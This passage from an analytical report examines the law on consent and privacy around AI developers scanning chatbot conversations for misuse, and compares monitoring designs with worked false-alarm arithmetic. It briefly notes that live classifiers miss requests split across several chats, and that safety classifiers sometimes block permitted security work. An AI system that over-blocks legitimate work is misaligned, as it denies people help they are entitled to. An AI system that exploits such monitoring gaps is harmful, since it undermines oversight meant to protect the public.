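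Developers can usually scan messages to their own chatbots without users' consent, because they are a party to the conversation. But section 632 of CIPA applies to parties as well as outsiders, so a developer that keeps logs may have to show that users agreed to the logging or expected it. Consent also matters for disclosures under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) and for scans in business deployments.

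### What counts as consent

The federal Wiretap Act requires only one party's consent, while CIPA requires consent from everyone in the conversation. People can consent expressly, such as by ticking a box, or implicitly, such as by staying on a call after hearing that the company is recording it. In either case, the notice has to describe the practice clearly enough for a reasonable person to understand it.

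The Ninth Circuit applied this standard in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024). Chrome users said Google had collected their browsing data even though they had not turned on the browser's sync feature. Google disclosed such collection in its general privacy policy, but its separate notice for Chrome suggested that it would not receive the data without sync. The court held that the trial judge should have asked whether a reasonable user reading these documents would think they had agreed to the collection. The ruling could make it harder for OpenAI to show that users consented, because its privacy policy allows broader disclosures than its April 2026 notice on referrals describes. A user who had read both could reasonably believe that OpenAI would not report a planned burglary.

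Consent to monitoring for one purpose does not necessarily cover another. In the Gmail case, Google relied on a clause that let it screen content and remove objectionable material. Judge Koh held that users who accepted this clause had agreed at most to that screening, not to scanning for advertisements. Her reasoning helps a developer that scans only for misuse and has told users so. But the wording has to be definite. In *Watkins*, the case about the overheard job interview, the court held that an employee does not consent to monitoring merely by knowing that the employer can monitor. "We may review your messages" is therefore weaker evidence of consent than "we scan every message".

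Users also have to be notified before monitoring begins. In 2022, at an earlier stage of *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, the Ninth Circuit held that CIPA requires consent in advance. The plaintiff had agreed to a website's privacy policy only after software recorded him filling in an insurance form. A chatbot that answers visitors before they have seen any terms creates the same problem for its developer.

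Recent rulings suggest that judges expect clearer notice when the subject is sensitive. In April 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a lawsuit by people who had used food banks' websites, which sent details of their visits to Meta. According to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026), the court found that the plaintiffs had consented because Meta's policies "explicitly notify" users that it receives such information and uses it for advertising. But the court also thought the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything sensitive. In June Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the same court let a customer of the pharmacy company Express Scripts continue a similar lawsuit, as Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports. Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy’s Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA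 Claims* (2026) adds that consent was not a reason to dismiss the claims about health information. People ask chatbots about everyday subjects such as recipes and sensitive ones such as miscarriages in the same conversation, so a developer has to make its notice clear enough for the sensitive subjects.

### Whether the user accepted the terms

Even a clear policy is poor evidence of consent if the user never accepted it. Austin Skaggs sued xAI in May 2026, alleging that it had disclosed his private conversations with Grok to third parties. xAI asked to move the case to Texas, where its terms require users to sue. On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused, because neither screen on which Skaggs had supposedly accepted the terms gave him enough notice of them.

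PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes a sign-up page with four buttons, then the line "Already have an account? Sign in", and at the very bottom a sentence in grey type about the terms. Freeman reasoned that a new user would probably stop reading at the line about existing accounts. On the chat page, the notice was far below the box where users type, and its links were not underlined. xAI persuaded her that someone who creates an optional account and often uses it for private matters should expect some terms to apply, but that did not make up for a notice the user was unlikely to see.

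The ruling concerned where Skaggs could sue, and a judge could still find that a user knew about monitoring from another source. But if a notice was too faint to bind him to suing in Texas, it is also weak evidence that he agreed to have his conversations scanned for safety. The lawyer Rob Freund pointed out that xAI could have avoided the dispute with a required checkbox.

Developers often revise their policies, and users may not have accepted the latest version. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also discusses a ruling of 11 August about a website on which tenants pay rent. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the site's arbitration clause because the owner could rewrite the terms at any time and visitors became bound by the new version simply by visiting. The court applied Maryland contract law, but a developer that begins a new kind of monitoring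 without telling users in advance would invite a similar objection.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

OpenAI's clearest statement about scanning is in its *EU privacy policy*, which lists preventing misuse as a reason for using personal data, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". A reasonable reader would understand that software may check every prompt, file and answer for misuse, whatever the subject. The statement does not cover scanning for advertising, and it leaves open whether people read the content, which OpenAI explains on separate safety pages. An American court would look at the US policy, which also lists preventing misuse as a purpose.

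In an archived version of its privacy policy, Anthropic lists a similar purpose, "to prevent and investigate fraud, abuse, and violations of our Usage Policy". This wording would clearly cover an investigation after a complaint, but it doesn't describe how Anthropic looks for violations, and a user might not gather from it that a classifier checks every message.

Anthropic tells users more about what happens next. Users can learn from its clause on conversations "flagged for Trust & Safety review" that the company flags and reviews some chats and may reuse them. In the archived wording, the clause would cover training a misuse classifier on a flagged chat, but not training the next general version of Claude on it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* notes that, to enforce its rules, Anthropic can also reconnect flagged content with an account after separating the two, which users might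 not expect.

OpenAI's stated purpose of preventing "harm to you or others" would not be enough alone to show that users had agreed to police referrals, since a company can prevent harm by refusing to answer. Its sharing clause and April notice also mention the authorities. Anthropic's clause on preventing serious harm should cover a case like the arrest in Florida. But a judge could find Anthropic's right to report users at its sole discretion too open-ended to show that a user had agreed to any particular report.

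### Lawsuits over tracking, contractors and children

Three lawsuits against OpenAI concern consent but do not challenge misuse monitoring. The rulings could still affect that monitoring because OpenAI tells users about its safety work in many of the documents at issue.

Amargo Couture, a Californian who asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent Meta and Google the topics of her conversations, her email address and other identifiers in real time, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*. Saje Lim had filed a similar case eight days earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reports, but dropped it the day Couture filed hers.

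OpenAI argues that Couture accepted its privacy policy when she created her account. It relies on the policy's wording about sending prompts to vendors and service providers, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). Couture then amended her complaint to quote OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people a day consult. OpenAI replied that its policy makes no exception for health or any other subject, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). Its latest reported filing, a motion to dismiss of 19 August, also argues that Couture agreed to the practice as a user of Facebook and Google (MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026)).

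If OpenAI wins on this general wording, developers could be fairly confident that a specific sentence about safety scanning would be enough to establish consent. If it loses because few users would think of Meta as a "service provider", that reasoning would not rule out relying on the specific sentence. The worst result for misuse monitoring would be a ruling, like the one in *Skaggs*, that the user never accepted the policy.

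The second lawsuit followed *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which 404 Media published on 14 September. Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the answers. The contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. OpenAI said the contractors do not see usernames and that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not know people were reading them. Two days after the report, two users filed a proposed class action alleging OpenAI misled them about their privacy by letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

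Hiding usernames reduces the harm to users but does not show that they agreed. Safety reviewers also cannot rely on it as much, because the company has to know which account to ban or report. OpenAI's position on safety review is stronger in another respect, because it publicly describes how trained staff read flagged chats. A ruling that users had not agreed to let outside companies read their chats would matter most to developers that outsource safety review without saying so. Google already mentions outside contractors in its notice.

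In the third case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on 13 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Eight state attorneys general made related claims on 14 October.

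People under 18 can generally cancel their contracts under California law, which gives children a good argument that the terms do not bind them. But in 2015 the Ninth Circuit ruled against children who sued Facebook, because they kept using it and so had not really rejected its terms. A federal law often requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13.

If the children win, OpenAI could probably still scan their messages for misuse, because the party exception does not depend on consent. Logs and voluntary disclosures would be harder to defend. A win could also lead OpenAI to monitor everyone else more, because it would need to know which users are children. OpenAI's policy for Europe already lists estimating users' ages among its reasons for processing data.

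### People who never signed up

Someone who phones a restaurant usually hasn't accepted any developer's terms, but may hear an announcement. The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* heard that her call "will be recorded". As Bleicher and Landis explain, she argues that this gave no notice that a separate AI company was receiving her words for its own purposes. She has a good point, because consent covers only what the notice describes. The announcement probably covers the restaurant's own recording, but it does not mention a developer that checks calls for misuse and may keep the flagged ones.

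One participant in a meeting may choose the software for everyone. Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, alleges that the AI notetaker Granola transcribed her words after another participant switched it on (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1652*). Granola captures sound from its customer's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. Her complaint quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won’t know it’s there." Customers can turn on a chat message or a video watermark to tell the others, but both are off by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). On some plans, Granola also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which the other participants cannot do.

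Granola's customer can usually give the one consent that federal law requires, but cannot consent for everyone else under CIPA. Chamberlain filed her case on 30 July 2026, and no ruling on it has been reported. The same federal court has since decided an early motion in a case against Otter.ai, whose notetaker allegedly asks only the host for permission (National Law Review). On 13 August Judge Eumi Lee allowed the plaintiffs' main wiretapping claims to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg had written the day before that a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for Granola, since Otter at least sends a bot that participants can see.

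Both cases are about transcription and training. A notetaker's developer that also scanned transcripts for threats would be monitoring every participant with the consent of only one. Judge Koh rejected a similar approach in the Gmail case, where Google argued that people accepted its scanning by writing to Gmail users.

Consent is least practical for people a user describes. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother has stopped taking his medication and bought a rifle. American eavesdropping laws mainly protect the people in a conversation, not those they talk about, so the brother has no obvious claim if the developer scans it. Under the GDPR, he has rights over information about him even though he has never used the chatbot. The developer must in principle tell him that it holds this information, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose of using it.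 His sister cannot consent for him. The same difficulty arises when users connect their address books to ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI data about people who do not use its services (ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*).

### Why consent is a weak basis under the GDPR

European law has stricter requirements for consent than American law does. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A regulator must look closely at whether the company requires users to consent to data processing that the service does not need.

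In the Facebook judgment of 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that users must be able to keep using a service even if they refuse data processing that their contract does not require. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing. This can work for advertising, but if a developer sold an unmonitored chatbot for €10 a month, people planning fraud or violence would have the strongest reason to buy it. If the developer offered no alternative, anyone who refused monitoring would lose the service, so the consent of everyone else would not be free.

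Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest instead, which does not depend on users having a choice about being monitored. In another archived version of its policy, Anthropic lists detecting misuse among its legitimate interests and mentions consent separately, as something the user may withdraw. The privacy notice still matters, because the GDPR requires companies to explain what they do with personal data, and a clear notice affects what users can reasonably expect.

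### What notice would probably be enough

The American rulings support some fairly confident estimates of what a developer would have to tell adults. Each kind of notice would be stronger if users had to tick a checkbox, or if the notice appeared next to the button they press.

| Kind of monitoring | Notice that would probably be enough in the United States | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
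| Automated scan of a first-party chat | A sentence at sign-up that software checks every message for misuse | Whether it also covers training a classifier on the message |
| Logs kept after the user deletes a chat | The retention period, shown where users delete chats or start temporary ones | Whether keeping the text counts as recording a confidential conversation |
| Human review | A statement that people, including any outside contractors, may read flagged chats | How prominently the developer must mention contractors |
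| Police referral | The kinds of danger that lead to a report, and what the company sends | Whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent under the SCA |
| Assistant or phone agent run for a business | The developer's name and its safety checks, before the customer types or speaks | Whether an ordinary recording announcement is enough |
| Meeting software | A notice to every participant before transcription starts | Whether staying in the meeting counts as consent |

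Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends getting affirmative consent from all meeting participants as the safer course. Getting everyone's consent would also be safer for calls about health or money.

The recent rulings on consent mostly concern advertising, website tracking and AI training, which companies do to make money. A judge might accept a shorter notice for safety scans, because users expect some checks for misuse, as they expect spam filters. But a judge might instead require a fuller notice than for advertising, because a flagged conversation can lead to a police visit.

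## What the rules mean for the design of monitoring

A developer that cannot rely on its users' consent can still lower its legal risk by changing how it monitors. It can discard text after scanning it, keep it for less time, let fewer people read it, or leave it on computers that someone else controls. These choices also affect which kinds of misuse the developer can find, and a design that reduces one legal risk often increases another.

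### Scanning during the answer

In the simplest design, a classifier scores the prompt and the answer while the model is responding, stops the answer if a score is too high, and then discards the text and the scores. Microsoft runs real-time filters of this general kind, with configurable blocking thresholds, on the models it sells through Azure.

A live classifier that saves nothing can catch an obviously dangerous request, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, but it misses a user who spreads the same request over ten innocent-looking chats. Staff also have no record to check before calling the police. If the classifier wrongly blocks a chemistry teacher, the developer has no copy of the conversation to learn from and must rely on complaints or invented test cases.

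This design is the most exposed to claims of interception, but it leaves no logs for a court to demand or a hacker to steal. In a business deployment, it also gives the developer its best defense under CIPA's capability test, provided that the developer is unable to use the text for anything else. A false alarm intrudes little on the user's privacy but denies them an answer they may need. Anthropic warns security professionals that its real-time classifiers may block work the company allows.

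### Keeping logs for a short time

Many developers keep business customers' text for about 30 days and flagged conversations for longer. OpenAI may keep API logs beyond its usual 30 days when reasonably necessary to protect its services "or any third party from harm", a condition that could cover most flagged conversations.

With logs, a developer can detect attacks that no single message would show. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools could detect an intruder. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as further examples. Logs also help a developer notice that a customer's password has been stolen, by comparing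 the thief's behaviour with the customer's usual traffic. A developer that keeps logs for only 30 days could still miss a plot that develops over several months.

A developer that keeps logs can scan messages after storing them, when the wiretap laws matter much less. But it then faces claims that it recorded confidential conversations, court orders to hand over the logs, and the GDPR's requirement to justify how long it keeps them. The developer could base that justification on its own past cases. If nearly all the attacks it found would have been visible within ten days, it would be hard to argue that keeping logs for 30 days is necessary.

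### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Developers attach exceptions to zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, current in November 2026, the company may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years and anything the law requires it to keep. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. The arrangement does not cover its consumer plans or features that need storage, such as batch processing, which stores data for 29 days. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. Willing sensibly advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also covers metadata and safety signals.

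These exceptions let the developer investigate the conversations that worry it most, while leaving few others that a court could demand. But when a business such as a bank deploys the developer's model, a plaintiff could cite the exceptions as evidence that the developer is able to use the bank's conversations.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer with zero retention, and required logs to be kept for 30 days. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it would pose "real risks to our business success", but called the rule essential. By November it also covered the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorised an exception.

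### Logs that the customer holds

Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers in September only as a stopgap, so the decision is weak evidence that the company could manage without logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the intended replacement, in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

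OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also leaves the text with the customer or encrypts it with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer who disagrees can share the text.

Both designs let software look for patterns across conversations while leaving the developer with little readable text to disclose. Police and litigants would mostly have to ask the customer for the text instead. A bank's customers might also expect the reviewers to see their messages. But the developer's software still reads the text, so a CIPA claim remains possible.

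The main weakness is that the customer may be the one misusing the model, and a company planning a fraud will not act on an alert about itself. OpenAI can respond to the alert, but it has to decide without seeing what the customer wrote. Neither company's announcement explains in technical detail how its software can analyze text that its staff cannot access.

### Who reads a flagged conversation

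A person who reads a whole conversation can often tell a murder plan from a crime novel when software cannot. Human review also helps a developer comply with Article 22 of the GDPR when banning a user. But it is the most intrusive step in monitoring, and reviewers cannot find anything that the software failed to flag.

Microsoft limits this intrusion in several ways. Its abuse-monitoring system selects a sample of a customer's prompts and answers when it detects signs of abuse. AI models normally review the sample first, without storing it, and people review it only if necessary. The reviewers are Microsoft employees who look up particular requests from secured computers after a manager has approved their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. This avoids sending conversations to staff in the United States, which would fall under the GDPR's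 separate rules on transfers, but it has no bearing on whether reading the conversations is necessary.

Contractors can cover extra languages and sudden increases in work, but they add legal risk. The developer has to tell European users about them, and an American plaintiff could more easily accuse an outside firm of eavesdropping than accuse the developer's own employees.

### Studying groups of conversations

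Aggregate analysis looks for trends and hides the individuals behind them. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, a model summarises each conversation. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a short description of each group, leaving out personal details. The system drops groups that are too small, so analysts see only descriptions of larger ones.

Analyzing conversations in groups can reveal a new kind of fraud before anyone has built a classifier for it. It can also reveal many accounts producing similar spam, even if no single chat looks suspicious, or a classifier that keeps flagging harmless role-playing games. It is poor at finding a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects ordinary users also hides the attacker. If staff could trace a group back to its accounts, they could investigate the attacker, but the system would lose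 much of its privacy advantage.

Anthropic still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to summarise conversations, because software processes each person's words. The finished descriptions may fall outside the GDPR if nobody can identify a person from them.

A developer can also mask personal details before it stores or studies text. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model for this that anyone can download. Masking reduces the harm from a leak, but a story about the only dentist in a village may identify her without using her name. Masking could also remove the name of an intended victim, which a safety reviewer would need.

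### Devices and sealed hardware

If the model runs on the user's own phone, the developer does not have to receive the conversation. A classifier on the phone can still block an answer, although a determined user may be able to disable the classifier. This design is also unavailable for the most capable models, which developers most want to monitor, because they are too large to run on a phone.

Sealed hardware lets a large model run on the developer's servers without staff being able to read the text. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory while it works. Through a process called remote attestation, it also issues a signed statement identifying the software it is running, so the user's device can check that software before sending anything. WhatsApp's private AI mode is broadly similar. A classifier inside the hardware can block an answer, and the designers could allow it to send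 out a limited alert.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that this technology can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the company can read the conversation that led to a ban. Updates matter for the capability test because a developer that can't read conversations today may be able to install software tomorrow that sends them to its staff. To persuade a court that it lacks the ability, the developer might have to let outsiders inspect each update before it takes effect.

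| Design | Misuse it can reveal | Misuse it tends to miss | Legal risk it lowers | Legal risk it leaves or raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifier, nothing stored | A dangerous request in one chat | Attacks spread over several chats | Court demands, leaks, excessive storage | Claims of interception |
| Short-term logs, flagged chats kept longer | Patterns across chats and accounts | Plots slower than the storage period | Interception, if scanning waits until the text is in storage | Recording claims, court demands, GDPR storage limits |
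| Zero retention with exceptions | Dangerous single chats, which staff may then investigate | Patterns among unflagged chats | Most court demands and leaks | The developer can still read some chats |
| Logs held by the customer | Patterns in that customer's traffic | Misuse by the customer itself | Demands for text from the developer | The developer's software still reads the text |
| Human review | What the user probably meant | Anything the software did not flag | Purely automated bans | The greatest intrusion, and more recipients if contractors take part |
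| Aggregate analysis | New trends, spam networks, classifier errors | A lone attacker | Staff reading individual chats | GDPR duties for the analysis, and small groups that identify people |
| On the device or in sealed hardware | What a built-in classifier recognises | Cases that a person would have to read | The developer's ability to use or disclose text | Difficulty meeting a duty to report |

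### How many innocent conversations a reviewer reads

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are dangerous. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones.

The classifier therefore flags 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. If staff read everything it flags, they read about 111 innocent conversations for each dangerous one. The general formula is:

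innocent conversations per dangerous one = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × h)

Here p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, f is the false-alarm rate and h is the hit rate.

Now suppose that a second, more careful classifier checks the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. It passes on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the innocent ones. Staff then read 81 dangerous conversations and 200 innocent ones, or about 2.5 innocent ones for each dangerous one. However, the system now misses 19 dangerous conversations instead of 10.

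The developer can recover most of that loss by making the first classifier more sensitive. If it catches 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, about 100,000 harmless conversations go to the second classifier, but only 2,000 of them reach a person.

| Set-up | Dangerous conversations read | Innocent conversations read | Innocent per dangerous | Dangerous conversations missed |
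|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90 | 10,000 | 111 | 10 |
| Two classifiers | 81 | 200 | 2.5 | 19 |
| More sensitive first classifier, then the second | 89 | 2,000 | 22 | 11 |

These figures are directly relevant to whether monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The last set-up finds nearly as many dangerous conversations as the first, while staff read only a fifth as many innocent ones. A European regulator could fairly ask a developer that uses one classifier why it has not tried adding a second.

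The choice between the two-classifier set-ups is harder. The more sensitive one finds eight additional dangerous conversations a day, but staff have to read 1,800 more innocent ones, or 225 for each additional dangerous one. That is probably disproportionate if the danger is spam, but easy to defend if it is mass murder. A developer should therefore set different thresholds for different harms.

The second classifier helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two similar models may both wrongly flag the same crime novels. If the second wrongly passed on 20 per cent of the innocent conversations instead of 2 per cent, staff in the basic two-classifier set-up would read 2,000 innocent conversations, or about 25 for each dangerous one.

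A developer that used one classifier and kept every flagged conversation for two years would accumulate about 7.4 million conversations, 99 per cent of them innocent. It could avoid keeping most of the innocent ones that long by deleting each conversation shortly after a second classifier or a reviewer dismissed the flag, leaving time for appeals.

### Why business deployments are the hardest case

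Dangerous conversations are probably rarer in a bank's assistant than in a general chatbot, because most of the bank's customers use the assistant to ask about their accounts. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a single classifier with the same error rates flags about 1,111 innocent conversations for each dangerous one. The developer may also be unable to tell which customer wrote a message, in which case the only account it can suspend is the bank's.

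The developer's legal position is also worse. The bank's customer may not know that the developer exists, the developer's own safety purpose can make it a controller under the GDPR, and the bank cannot consent on the customer's behalf under CIPA. Some businesses also hold information that outsiders are not allowed to see. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may read privileged legal material and drug-safety reports.

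When customers use a model through a cloud provider, that provider may also hold the text. Anthropic says it is the data processor when customers use Claude through its own API or Microsoft Foundry, while the cloud provider is the processor on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages. Two banks using the same model may therefore have to ask different companies where their customers' conversations are held.

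Contracts can deal with some of these problems. The developer can require the bank to tell customers, before they start typing, who the developer is and that it runs safety checks. If the bank doesn't, the developer has a claim against the bank but still lacks the customers' consent. The developer therefore has good reason to check what its clients' customers see.

A contract can also bar other uses of the conversations, but under the capability test a technical barrier gives stronger protection than a promise. Microsoft lets customers it has exempted from abuse-log storage confirm in their Azure settings that content logging is off. The setting would be useful evidence in court, but it would not prove that software had stopped reading the messages.

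Under Microsoft's exemption, called modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft does not store a customer's prompts for human review, and people do not review them. Automated review may continue, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft offers the exemption only to customers that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. A small clinic may therefore be unable to get the exemption, even if its patients' messages are more sensitive than those of a large retailer's customers.

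Customers also need to check the terms for preview features. Microsoft permits its employees to review flagged data from previews of generative AI services unless the documentation for that preview rules it out, so a company that had arranged an exemption could lose its protection by trying a new feature.

The bank can also do some of the scanning itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* describes a system that sends each prompt through the customer's own server before it reaches Claude. Companies mainly want to stop employees from leaking secrets, but the same server could also scan for fraud or threats. Microsoft has offered a related tool since 2024 that gives businesses information about potentially abusive users, according to *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024).

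Customers expect their bank to read what they write to it, and the bank can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. But a bank knows much less than Anthropic about how people attack AI models, and the developer is still involved in the conversation even if the bank does the scanning. For ordinary misuse, the best arrangement is probably for the developer's software to scan conversations and the bank's staff to read what it flags, with a notice that names the developer. The developer would still need the power to suspend a bank that ignored serious flags.

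### Whether legal caution weakens detection

Safety teams can object that these designs let lawyers decide what the company can detect. A short storage period makes slow attacks harder to detect, and reviewers cannot correct the software's mistakes in conversations they cannot open. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" when a customer has opted out of human review.

Anthropic's experience also supports the objection. On 1 September it wrote that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient", yet in the same announcement it restored zero retention for eligible customers. Those customers had pushed for the change partly because of privacy rules. The GDPR allows storage that a company can justify, so Willing goes too far in writing that storing the data violates it. But a bank's lawyers may refuse a product because they doubt the justification,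 even if a regulator would have accepted it.

The clearest evidence that legal doubt can lead companies to stop detecting abuse comes from messaging. When the ePrivacy Directive began to cover messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning for child sexual abuse material in the EU. Reports from the EU to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children fell by more than half over the next few months, though this doesn't measure how many children the police could have helped. Chatbot developers are in a better position, because the directive probably does not cover ordinary chats with a model.

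Some privacy measures may improve detection. OpenAI's checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately, whereas Private Safety Processing is meant to find patterns across interactions. Strict logging can also drive customers away from monitored models. Willing reports that companies including Microsoft restricted their internal use of Anthropic's models because of the 30-day rule. If those companies moved to a competitor that monitored less, the rule would not have protected anyone from their misuse.

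Nor did privacy rules prevent detection in the Tumbler Ridge case, since OpenAI had already found and reviewed the account.

Where monitoring is weaker, developers can also limit what a customer may do. Anthropic gives approved customers wider access to its models for security work, but on Amazon Bedrock it requires them to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It seems reasonable that a company wanting help with potentially dangerous tasks has to accept monitoring suited to them.

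A developer could measure how much detection it loses without logs by planting the same test attacks in logged and unlogged accounts and publishing how many it found in each. It would need similar figures to justify its logs in Europe. If it found many more attacks in the logged accounts, it would have a strong case for keeping the logs. Otherwise, it would have trouble showing they were necessary.
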